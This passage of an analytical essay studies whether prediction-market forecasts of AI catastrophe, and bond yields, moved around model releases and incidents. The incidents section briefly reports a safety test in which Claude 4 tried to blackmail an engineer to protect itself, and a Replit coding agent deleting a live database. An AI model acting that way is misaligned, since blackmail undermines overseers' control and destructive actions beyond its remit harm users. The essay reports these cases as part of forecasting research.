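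Finally, the researcher can check which site moved first. If Manifold moves on the day of a release and Metaculus follows three days later, the delay alone doesn't show whether Metaculus forecasters copied Manifold's price or reacted more slowly to the same news. On the 64 paired questions, Metaculus tended to update faster, but a commenter argued that busy prediction markets should react within minutes and Metaculus within days.

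Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets offer a cleaner test because they were not based on news. If Metaculus forecasts on the matching questions later moved, on average, in the same direction as the bets, the most likely reason would be that forecasters copied Manifold.

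## How forecasts moved around model releases

Nobody seems to have published an event study of catastrophe forecasts around model releases. The closest is the bond study in which Andrews and Farboodi used a Metaculus forecast about general AI to sort their 30 release dates. For the catastrophe questions, the only public data are scattered readings, often months apart.

### Bond yields and the date of general AI

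In a simple economic model, people save less if they expect AI to make them far richer or to kill them. Borrowers then have to offer higher returns, so news that makes either outcome more likely should raise the yields on long-term US government bonds.

Bond yields fell around model releases. The average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields were still lower six weeks later.

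To find out which releases were behind this, Andrews and Farboodi used the Metaculus question on when the first general AI system will arrive, which has more than 1,900 forecasters. To qualify, a single system must pass a demanding Turing test, have general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. They compared the median forecast date 15 trading days before and after each release. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13, and yields fell mainly around the first group.

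The table gives the two-sided p-values for the change in yields, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Placebo dates, 15 days each side | Placebo dates, 30 days each side | Time shift, 15 days each side | Time shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 with an earlier AI date | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 with a later AI date | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

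Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the AI date moved and by how far yields moved, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 would mean identical orders, and 0 would mean no relation. With 15 days on each side of a release, the correlation was 0.59 for 20-year Treasury bonds and 0.61 for ten-year inflation-protected bonds, with a corrected p-value of 0.3%. With 30 days on each side, no correlation was above 0.26 and the corrected p-value was 44%.

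The ranking test treats the 30 releases as independent observations, although several have windows that mostly overlap. With only 15 independent observations, a correlation of 0.59 would still have a p-value of about 2%, before any correction for the number of bonds tested.

The result doesn't depend on a single release. GPT-4 and the first Claude came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, so the fall in yields could have been a reaction to the banking crisis. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three of the 17 dates in turn. Yields still fell around the remaining dates, although the fall was no longer statistically significant when certain pairs or triples were left out.

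The fall in yields around the 17 releases remained significant at longer maturities after controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The same was true when the placebo dates came only from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, economic data releases or Treasury auctions. Yields fell around releases in each of the three years, and also when the list included releases from Meta and DeepSeek.

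### What the fall in yields could mean

Under the simple model, lower yields mean investors expected slower growth, or thought extinction or extreme abundance less likely. Bond prices can't separate extinction from abundance, because savings are worthless in both. If growth explains the whole fall, the average release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. If extreme outcomes explain it, the average release lowered their combined annual probability by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases that adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.9%, which is hard to believe.

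Andrews and Farboodi could partly check the second explanation. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both become worthless after extinction, so a change in extinction risk alone shouldn't affect their relative price. But ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones. A change in the probability of extreme outcomes therefore can't be the whole explanation.

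Economists have proposed three other explanations. Good news about AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, so that people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer. It may enrich wealthy households, which save more of their money and so increase demand for bonds. Or faster growth may improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer. The evidence for the last is weak, because the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around releases.

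None of these explanations shows why yields fell around the 17 releases but didn't rise around the other 13. They also leave open whether lower yields had anything to do with fear of AI. The study is good evidence that investors reacted to something around releases, but it is very little evidence of which way their estimates of catastrophe moved.

### Whether the AI date itself reacted

The study uses Metaculus to sort releases, but doesn't test whether the expected date of general AI moves more around releases than at other times. The date moved one way around 17 releases and the other way around 13, which can't settle this, because a split at least that uneven would occur 58% of the time if both directions were equally likely. For a significant result, the date would have to move the same way around at least 21 of the 30 releases. Even if each release had a 60% chance of moving the date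 earlier, there would be only about an 18% chance that 21 or more did.

The split is even less informative because the windows overlap. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out two days apart, so the median changed by almost the same amount around both. The median moved around all 30 releases, but the median date on a busy question probably moves at least slightly in any six-week period.

Andrews and Farboodi came closer to a direct test in a September 2025 draft, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that some of Metaculus' capability forecasts moved to earlier dates around releases, while others showed no effect.

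The sorting could also make the bond result look significant even if releases had no effect. The real releases are labeled "earlier" or "later" by how the AI date moved around them, but the placebo test assigns those labels to its random dates at random. If yields and the AI date tend to fall in the same weeks for a reason unrelated to releases, choosing the "earlier" releases also selects weeks in which yields fell. The result for all 30 releases avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels.

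A stricter test would label each placebo date by how the AI date moved around it. A researcher could also use the same data to test whether Metaculus forecasters react to releases at all, by comparing the size of those movements with the size of movements around real releases. This comparison would work best for 2023 and 2024, because 2025 has few days without a release nearby.

### Human-level AI before 2040

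To explain why yields didn't rise around the 13 releases, Andrews and Farboodi looked at a second Metaculus question, on whether AI will reach human-level intelligence before 2040. The forecast went up and down from 2016, then rose steeply from January to June 2022. It rose again after ChatGPT's launch that November, and from autumn 2023 it stayed above 95%.

The first rise came before any release on the list, during the months when the expected date of general AI came six years closer after several impressive AI papers. An event study that begins with ChatGPT therefore misses one of the largest changes in what forecasters expected AI to be able to do.

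Around the 17 releases, the human-level forecast rose seven times, fell once and otherwise stayed flat, for an average gain of 1.3 percentage points. Around the 13 releases, it rose three times and fell once, for an average gain of 0.5 points. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were good news about AI on the whole, though less good than the others, which would explain why yields didn't rise.

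The timing of the releases accounts for much of the difference between the two averages. Almost all of the movement came in 2022 and 2023, when five of the 17 releases in the first group came out but only two of the 13 in the second. If the forecast had risen by the same amount around each of those seven and not moved around the others, the first group's average would still have been almost twice the second's. The ten rises and two falls also need to be compared with changes around other dates, because a forecast that is climbing for any reason will rise around most dates.

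### The doubling between 2022 and 2023

Between 19 June 2022 and 24 September 2023, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 implied by Metaculus' skill-weighted forecasts rose from 3.06% to 6.16%. The implied chance that AI would nearly wipe out humanity rose from 1.56% to 3.39%. These are increases of 0.73 and 0.79 in log-odds.

The forecast probability that AI would kill 95% of humanity rose almost entirely because forecasters came to think an AI catastrophe more likely. Their probability that such a catastrophe would go on to kill 95% of humanity rose only from about 51% in 2022 to 55% in 2023.

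Greater pessimism about catastrophes in general explains only part of the rise in the AI forecast. The combined forecast for all the listed causes, including nuclear war and pandemics, rose from 9.7% to 12.7%, and AI's share of that total rose from 32% to 49%. If AI's share had stayed at 32%, the forecast for an AI catastrophe would have reached only about 4%.

Four dates on the release list fall between the two readings: those of ChatGPT, Google's Bard, GPT-4 with the first Claude, and Claude 2. Dividing the rise of 0.73 equally among them gives 0.18 each, which happens to match the shift expected from one impressive release. So releases could account for the whole doubling if all four were impressive and the forecasts fully reflected forecasters' changes of mind.

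But two readings 15 months apart can't separate the effect of the releases from other causes. The period also includes the pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk, and some forecasters may still have been adjusting to the progress of early 2022. Predictions across the Ragnarök series grew from just over 3,000 to about 5,000, so many of the opinions behind the second reading may have been new. Readings from just before and after ChatGPT and GPT-4 would be much better evidence of the releases' effect.

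### AI's share of the blame since 2024

The Ragnarök question on whether AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe has the most readings after 2023. Nobody seems to have published its daily history, but the table lists the available readings in their most likely order. One comes from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that compares Metaculus and Manifold forecasts.

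| Probable date | Forecasters | Median | Middle half of forecasts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 368 | 35% | not given | Metaculus |
| About 10 October 2024 | not given | 37% | not given | Metaculus |
| Early 2025 | not given | 40% | 15% to 75% | *Probability of AI-caused disaster* |
| Between late 2024 and March 2025 | 384 | 30% | 10% to 67% | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | 415 | 25% | 10% to 50% | Metaculus |
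| June 2026 | 468 | 25% | not given | Metaculus |

The 30% reading could date from the end of 2024 or from as late as March 2025, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the 40% reading. The spread of forecasts slightly favours the later date. If the 40% reading came first, the upper quartile fell each time, from 75% to 67% and then to 50%. Otherwise, it rose from 67% to 75% before falling to 50%.

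AI's share fell from 35% in September 2024 to 25% in August 2025, a drop of 0.48 in log-odds. There were at least nine release dates between the two readings. If releases generally made forecasters more worried, something else more than offset the effect.

Greater worry about other dangers explains only about half of the fall in AI's share of the risk, from 40% in early 2025 to 25% in August. Multiplying the Ragnarök forecasts together gives a chance of AI catastrophe of 11.1% in October 2024 (0.30 × 0.37), 13.2% in early 2025 and 8.8% in August 2025 (0.35 × 0.25). The chance of a catastrophe from other causes rose from about 20% in early 2025 to 26% in August, which alone would have lowered AI's share only to 33%.

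Forecasters also came to think an AI catastrophe would be less deadly. A commenter on Manifold, apparently writing in 2023, quoted a 75% Metaculus forecast that such a catastrophe would kill at least 95% of humanity. The forecast was 68% in October 2024 and 30% in September 2025. Combined with the forecasts on the other two questions, this put the chance of near-extinction from AI at 7.5% in autumn 2024 and about 2.6% a year later.

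On questions like these, a significant change in a forecast does not always imply that something important has happened, although *Probability of AI-caused disaster* argues that it does. While the forecast for AI's share fell from 35% to 25%, 47 people joined the question. If nobody else had updated, the newcomers would have had about 71% of the weight in the median, enough to cause the fall by themselves.

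The median was still 25% in June 2026, after another 53 people had joined and despite at least five more model releases by the end of 2025. It may have moved in between, but these later readings make a temporary drop less likely and show that the lower figure was not just the opinion of the people forecasting in August 2025.

### Readings around four releases

No catastrophe question seems to have a published price history around the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1 or GPT-5. Some readings date from close to a release, and a few related markets provide some of the missing evidence.

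The available history for GPT-4 covers bets on the launch itself. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?*, by a Manifold employee, describes a first spike in the launch market in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot for its Bing search engine and people suspected that it ran on GPT-4. The chatbot did run on GPT-4, but a market on that question hovered at 50–60%. The launch market jumped again on 9 March, when a Microsoft executive in Germany said the model was about to come out. GPT-4 was released five days later.

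A window of 15 trading days before GPT-4's launch includes the executive's remark but not the earlier Bing release, which already ran on GPT-4. Some forecasters had therefore been using the model before the window began, without knowing what it was. If its abilities worried them, they may already have raised their forecasts.

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The 35% reading of AI's share probably dates from shortly afterwards, because the Metaculus page displayed news stories about the model, including one in which a scientist warned that it was "particularly dangerous". About four weeks after the release, the forecast was 37%, a rise of only 0.09 in log-odds. There is no reading from just before the release, so the 35% may already include any immediate reaction.

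DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Three days earlier, a list of related questions beside Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025* showed a 4% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. Some weeks later, *Probability of AI-caused disaster* gave the price as 5%. Both figures are rounded, so the rise in log-odds could be anything from almost nothing (4.4% to 4.5%) to 0.47 (3.5% to nearly 5.5%). The prices as quoted imply a rise of 0.23, which is more than an impressive release should produce. Google and OpenAI also released models on 30 and 31 January, so even exact prices might not isolate R1's effect.

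*Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that the price of Manifold's market on an AI disaster killing 100,000 people before 2029 had been fairly stable for the few months before the post. On Metaculus, the median date for an AI catastrophe, assuming one happens, had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for more than a year, a period that included most or all of the seven release dates of 2024. But the Manifold market had only 28 traders, and the post suggests that the Metaculus date was stable partly because few people were making new predictions.

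Manifold had a market on how its own traders would react to GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. It resolves Yes if Manifold's probability that AI will pass a strict Turing test by the end of 2029 was higher a month after the release than at midnight before it, even by a fraction of a percent. In October 2025, when both probabilities could already be checked, traders gave Yes a 9% chance. In May 2026, the market was still unresolved, with Yes at 11%.

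The Turing test forecast probably did not rise in the month after GPT-5. There is some doubt because the creator planned to take the second price at an undisclosed time "after around a month". The rules also twice refer to the underlying market as the "x-risk market", apparently a leftover from a similar question about extinction. The market had only about 45 traders, so its price may be weak evidence of what most Manifold users thought.

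The evidence on catastrophe forecasts around GPT-5's release is no clearer. Between July and October 2025, Manifold's price for a billion-dollar AI disaster by the end of 2026 fell by more than the shrinking time left could explain, while its price for one by the end of 2029 rose. News that dangerous systems would arrive later than expected might explain the fall, but not the rise. At least four other models were released during or close to that period.

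### Why capability forecasts could move alone

By autumn 2023, Metaculus forecasters were more than 95% sure that human-level AI would arrive before 2040, so further progress could add little to a forecast of catastrophe by 2100. If a catastrophe requires human-level AI, and the danger once it exists stays the same, raising the chance that it arrives from 95% to 99% would multiply the chance of catastrophe by only 1.04, while raising it from 60% to 95% would multiply it by about 1.6. This could help explain why Metaculus' catastrophe forecasts rose between 2022 and 2023 but not afterwards.

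The timing of general AI can still matter if forecasters think an early arrival is more dangerous, as Manifold traders seem to. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports a market that gave a 32% chance of human extinction if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives by 2030. Manifold's markets on extinction by 2060 or a later date were at only 12–13%. A release that added five percentage points to the chance of superintelligence by 2030 should therefore raise those prices by up to 1.6 points, or about 0.14 in log-odds.

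Manifold's probability of extinction by 2100 rose slightly, from 12–13% in early 2025 to 14% in June 2026, according to Accrue. A single model release could explain the whole rise, but the period included at least ten. Either most of those releases did little to make traders expect superintelligence sooner, or few traders applied their views on AI progress to the extinction market.

Because of how the Ragnarök questions are worded, a frightening model release could also lower the share of catastrophe risk that forecasters attribute to AI. AI counts as the cause only if the catastrophe results mainly from the deployment of AI systems. If a new model made it easier for terrorists to engineer a virus, some forecasters would probably count the extra danger under biotechnology. The forecast chance of a global catastrophe would then rise while AI's share fell, as happened between October 2024 and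 August 2025. Nobody has shown that forecasters reasoned this way, but if they did, a researcher who followed only AI's share could wrongly conclude that they had become less worried about AI.

Capability questions also show small changes more easily. The question on general AI has over four times as many forecasters as the one on AI's share of the blame, and its median can move by a few days, while the other moves in whole percentage points. The human-level AI question has even more forecasters, but it did not move around 18 of the 30 releases, mainly because it was already so close to 100%.

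## How forecasts moved around AI incidents

The clearest rise around an AI incident in 2025 came in a small Manifold market, in the weeks when Anthropic reported that Claude 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. Forecasts of larger disasters mostly stayed flat or fell during that year's other incidents. Some of those questions had almost no activity, so a flat line may only mean that nobody was trading.

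### The blackmail tests

Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* has separate prices for 13 kinds of incident, most of them much less severe than a catastrophe. A "serious" incident, for example, requires only a death, a serious injury or more than $100,000 of damage. Copies of the page exist from 18 April and 24 May 2025, before and after Anthropic released Claude 4 and its safety report on 22 May. The table shows the six prices that differed most from those expected under deadline decay, assuming a constant risk for the rest of the year.

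| Type of incident in 2025 | 18 April | 24 May, from decay alone | 24 May, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm by a misaligned agent | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| Cybersecurity incident due to a misaligned agent | 40% | 36% | 46% |
| Serious incident involving persuasion or blackmail by AI | 37% | 33% | 38% |
| Another deadly crime planned with a chatbot | 66% | 60% | 66% |
| Death caused by an AI medical system | 43% | 38% | 33% |
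| Cybersecurity incident caused by an AI system in live use | 45% | 40% | 35% |

The two prices on misaligned agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, ended 13 and 10 percentage points above the level expected from decay alone. These abnormal shifts, about 0.56 and 0.44 in log-odds, are more than twice the 0.18 that an impressive release might produce. The other seven prices ended within two percentage points of the level expected from decay alone.

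The test couldn't make any of these options resolve Yes, because nobody at the fictional company lost money or came to harm. For the options on misaligned agents, the market's creator also requires unambiguous proof that an AI system acted "maliciously and intentionally". So if the safety report raised these prices, traders must have reasoned that misbehaviour in a test made real misbehaviour more likely by December.

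The three options on misaligned agents and blackmail came first, second and fourth out of thirteen. If the options moved independently, three picked in advance would do that well less than 1% of the time. But they may not have moved independently, because anyone worried about misaligned agents would probably buy more than one of them. The total traded on Manifold rose from 961 mana in the April copy to 1,296 in the May copy, a difference worth about $3. The number of traders rose from 20 to 27, and one newcomer could have moved more than one of the prices.

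The blackmail option, which is closest to the test, ended only five points above its decay path. That may be noise, since the medical option ended five points below its own path for no obvious reason. The window opens almost five weeks before the safety report and closes two days after it, so the bets may have come before anyone outside Anthropic could read the report. Manifold's trade records would show which came first, but they couldn't separate the effect of the report from that of Claude 4, which came out on the same day.

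### Grok's posts and the deleted database

Prices in Manifold's billion-dollar market didn't move between April and 22 July 2025. The total traded rose by only about 100 mana between 7 April and Manifold's copy of 12 July, and not at all in the next ten days.

Four days after Grok posted its antisemitic messages on 8 July, the prices were no higher than in April. The rules gave traders almost no reason to react, because they exclude cases in which an AI's statements hurt its owner's reputation and cause the share price to fall. The posts did mostly that kind of damage, as did the Bing chatbot's threats to users in February 2023.

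Around 18 July, a customer reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database. Nobody traded in the billion-dollar market in the days around the report, so we can't tell from its flat prices what traders thought of it. The loss was also far below a billion dollars, so they may have had no reason to move the price. The smaller market on 2025 incidents, however, counts the deletion of important data from a live system as a "cybersecurity incident" if AI was the direct cause. The Replit case could take that market's option on misaligned agents to nearly 100%, depending on whether the market's creator thinks the agent acted with intent.

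### The suicide lawsuit and the espionage campaign

On 26 August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's part in his death. At about that time, Metaculus's forecast of the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill 95% of humanity rose. It was 22% in early August, according to a list beside Tamay's question on population decline, and 30% by September, a rise of 0.42 in log-odds.

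The lawsuit is unlikely to have caused the jump, because one death has hardly any bearing on whether a disaster that had already killed 800 million people would go on to kill nearly everyone else. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 on 7 August, and a few newcomers with high estimates could have moved the median. The forecast was unsteady anyway and had stood at 45% around March. A researcher who started from the jump and searched the news for an explanation would have found at least two events that fit.

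The billion-dollar market shows no sign of a reaction either. Its probability of a disaster by the end of 2025 fell from 15% in July to 8% in October, and the approaching deadline alone would have lowered it to about 7%. One death is only 1% of the threshold, and separate incidents aren't counted together, so lawsuits over unconnected deaths would never reach it. Manifold lists a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves as an example that would qualify.

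Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* can count such cases more easily because it includes suicides and allows a clearly linked chain of incidents. Its price was 70% with three traders in December 2025 and 73% with six traders in February 2026. Both readings came months after the lawsuit.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025 also falls between readings taken months apart. The forecast that, if a global catastrophe occurred, AI would be the cause was 27% with 433 forecasters in October 2025, according to a list beside lbiii's question, and 25% with 468 forecasters on Metaculus in June 2026. The forecast that an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of humanity was 30% in both September 2025 and June 2026.

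Neither forecast ended higher, but a reaction could have risen and faded within the eight months, and developers released several models in that time. If none of the first 433 forecasters had updated, the 35 newcomers would have had about 58% of the weight. These readings don't support any conclusion about the campaign.

### Sam Altman's dismissal

OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and he was back within a week. The dismissal was neither a model release nor an incident, so if catastrophe forecasts jumped after it, forecasters must also learn from news about who controls the developers.

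The direction is hard to predict. Someone who saw the board as a check on a reckless company might have lowered their forecast when it removed Altman, then raised it above the old level when he returned. Someone who thought the board erratic might have done the reverse. A three-week window would include both events and could show no net change. Manifold's record of individual trades could separate the reactions to each.

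It remains unclear whether the dismissal moved catastrophe forecasts. The Ragnarök readings from September 2023 and autumn 2024 cannot settle this, because they are about a year apart and the earlier ones are skill-weighted forecasts while the later ones are community predictions.

### The questions closest to real accidents

Metaculus' question on an AI malfunction that kills 100 people or costs $1 billion before 2032 should be among the most sensitive to incidents. The forecast rose from 75% with 135 forecasters to 80% with 136 by 22 January 2025, months before the blackmail tests. Comparing the 75% reading only with a later one, 80% with 141 forecasters, could make the rise look like a response to the events of 2025. One newcomer would have had less than 5% of the weight, but that might still have moved the median from 75% to 80% if most people enter round numbers. The forecast was still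 80% that autumn.

The companion question, on 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, was steady until 2025. One forecaster cited 25% in a 2024 exercise by Samotsvety, and the Metaculus forecast was the same that December, with 36 forecasters. It rose to 40% during the year of the incidents, but the few people who joined in that time could have caused the rise by themselves.

The two short-deadline questions on AI cyberattacks both resolved No, with final forecasts of 0.5% or less. One, on Metaculus, was about a major attack that uses a large language model "in some important way". The other, by dschwarz and will_aldred, was about a billion-dollar infrastructure disaster.

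Any such forecast decays to near zero in its last days, whatever happened in the months before, so these final figures don't show that forecasters ignored incidents. Only the full histories could reveal a jump in, say, the spring of 2024. The outcomes do establish that no incident met either question's criteria before 2025.

Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign less than eleven months after both questions closed. A language model clearly had an important role in that attack, though people could argue over whether the role was "major". A forecaster who was right to give a probability of 0.4% for the last days of 2024 could reasonably have given a much higher one for all of 2025.

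### Damage without danger

The dispute over DeepSeek shows that an event can settle one question while giving forecasters almost no evidence about another. Forecasters discussed whether the trillion-dollar fall in technology shares in January 2025 counted as damage from AI, because two Manifold markets, with deadlines of 2030 and 2070, did not explicitly exclude it.

On a literal reading, the sell-off was ten times the 2030 market's threshold and roughly equal to the 2070 market's, so both prices should have risen close to 100%. Some weeks later they were 32% and 44%. Traders evidently didn't expect the markets' creators to count the sell-off.

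If the creators had accepted the literal reading, the 2030 market would have jumped from about a third to certainty, even though the sell-off had killed nobody and no AI system had malfunctioned. Any effect on extinction forecasts should have come from the model's capabilities, which did not depend on whether the shares fell.

The blackmail test, by contrast, did no damage, so it couldn't bring any damage threshold closer. But it bears directly on whether an AI system might act against people to protect itself, and for someone who fears extinction through loss of control, it may have been the most important incident of the year.

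### Why the shifts were small

Forecasters may have already expected the incidents. On Metaculus, they give an 80% chance that an AI malfunction will kill 100 people or cost $1 billion before 2032. Learning that one had happened could therefore raise a 2% forecast of extinction to at most 2.5% (0.02 / 0.8). In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050.

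But if people expect incidents, a long stretch without them should lower the forecast. Suppose forecasters see an 80% chance of a malfunction of that size by the deadline, and one would raise their extinction forecast from 2% to 2.2%. If the deadline passes without one, the forecast has to drop to 1.2%, because 0.8 × 2.2% + 0.2 × 1.2% = 2%. So forecasters who react little to an accident because they expected it should react strongly when none happens. In this example, the rise is 0.10 in log-odds and the fall is 0.52.

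The incidents may also have been the wrong kind of evidence. In an argument for treating AI like other hazards, scrooge mcduck suggests that AI disasters probably follow some sort of power law, in which small disasters are common, large ones are rare, and a single curve relates size to frequency. The user has two series of Manifold markets on death tolls, with deadlines of 2029 and 2040. In the 2040 series, the price was 78% for 100 deaths and 7% for a billion deaths. If the risk is constant over time, those prices imply 1.51 and 0.073 expected disasters, so each tenfold increase in the death toll cuts the expected number by only about 35%.

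If the shape of that curve is fixed, news about small accidents also changes the forecast for large ones. An incident that doubled the expected number of disasters of every size would raise the 78% to 95% and the 7% to 14%. Some people who worry about AI reject the curve and expect a few deaths in self-driving cars and some expensive hacks, followed within a few years by the sudden death of everyone. On that view, the 7% need not change when the 78% does. scrooge mcduck thinks these people lack the evidence to depart so far from the pattern of other disasters.

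The Samotsvety forecasters reasoned more like the people who reject the curve. They estimated the chance that various hazards would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten. For pandemics, they started from four in the past century, which gives 34% for a decade. For AI, six individual estimates ranged from 1% to 40%, and the forecasters gave no count of past incidents in their published comments. One forecaster put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, and the chance of a million deaths at 70% with it and 20% without it, which comes to 40% overall (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2).

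Similarly, two commenters under a Manifold market on human extinction before 2030 disagreed about the risk without mentioning an accident. One, a trader who thought 14% wasn't absurd, argued from the expected arrival of powerful AI. The other, a sceptic, wanted a plausible mechanism that could kill everybody, and saw more risk from superintelligence in a few decades than in the next seven years.

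The forecasts may also have been unable to reflect the incidents, because the questions' rules excluded the harm or too few people were trading. Both problems clearly affected the billion-dollar market in July 2025.

These explanations predict different patterns, so a researcher with full histories could tell them apart.

| Explanation | Forecasts of small disasters after an incident | Extinction forecasts after an incident | Other signs |
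|---|---|---|---|
| Already expected | Little change | Little change | Bigger shifts after surprising incidents; falls in quiet spells |
| Wrong kind of evidence | Rise | No change | People return to the extinction question and keep their numbers |
| Unable to register it | No change where the rules exclude the harm or nobody trades | Little change | A rise only on similar questions with looser rules or more traders |

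The 2025 record slightly supports the idea that incidents are the wrong kind of evidence about extinction. Between early 2025 and October, the forecast for an AI disaster causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage rose from 25% to 40%. Over the same months, the forecast on will_aldred's question about extinction within five years of AGI fell from 7% to 2%, and the forecast on lbiii's question about a population below 5,000 stayed at 2%. But the question that rose had 41 forecasters, and a similar question with a lower threshold and 141 forecasters didn't move. Forecasters' comments are probably better evidence, and they suggest that people who forecast extinction mostly argue from what future AI will be able to do.

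Comparing similar questions with different rules would be a useful further test. The Manifold market on a million deaths or $100 billion includes misuse, while scrooge mcduck's markets exclude an AI that follows an authorised person's orders. Hackers directed the espionage campaign, so it bore more directly on the market that includes misuse. If that market's price rose in November 2025 and the others didn't, the rules would be a likely reason for small shifts elsewhere.

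### What the quiet years should have done

No AI disaster on the scale of these questions happened between 2023 and 2025, or at least none that led to a Yes resolution. One user wrote "Already has" under the billion-dollar market, and another asked for an example, but the thread contains none. Anyone who judges AI by its accident record should have lowered their forecasts after three years of rapid adoption without a large accident.

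Laplace's rule of succession, which Samotsvety used for volcanoes and solar storms, gives a rough idea of how much. After n years without an event, it puts the chance of at least one in the next m years at

m / (n + m + 1)

Someone who starts counting in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, should give the 100-death malfunction a 70% chance at the end of 2024, after two years without one and with seven left before 2032. After another year without one, they should give it 60%, a fall of 0.44 in log-odds. Deadline decay alone would lower the forecast only to 64%. The rest of the fall comes from learning that such accidents are rarer than they seemed.

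Metaculus' forecast was 80% in both January 2025 and the autumn. If the risk had stayed constant, the forecast should have fallen to about 76% as the time remaining shrank. It was therefore roughly 0.23 higher in log-odds than expected, and the gap would be larger if forecasters should also have lowered their estimate of the risk after the quiet months. Either forecasters had found new reasons for concern that offset those months, or most of them hadn't returned to the question.

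Laplace's rule needs adjustment to be a fair guide to AI, because it assumes that every year is equally dangerous, and companies gave AI systems far more to do in 2025 than in 2023. The starting year also matters a great deal. Counting from 2015 would have given only 39% at the end of 2024. And people who expect a catastrophe only from much stronger systems can fairly say that quiet years with weaker ones are weak evidence about the risk.

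Some forecasts did fall during the three years without a disaster, including both Ragnarök forecasts about AI. The lack of disasters probably doesn't explain the drop. Three quiet years are much stronger evidence about accidents that kill 100 people than about the near-extinction of humanity, so people who learn from accident records should have lowered their forecasts of small disasters first. On Metaculus, the forecasts for the two malfunction questions stayed flat or rose while forecasts of more extreme outcomes fell.
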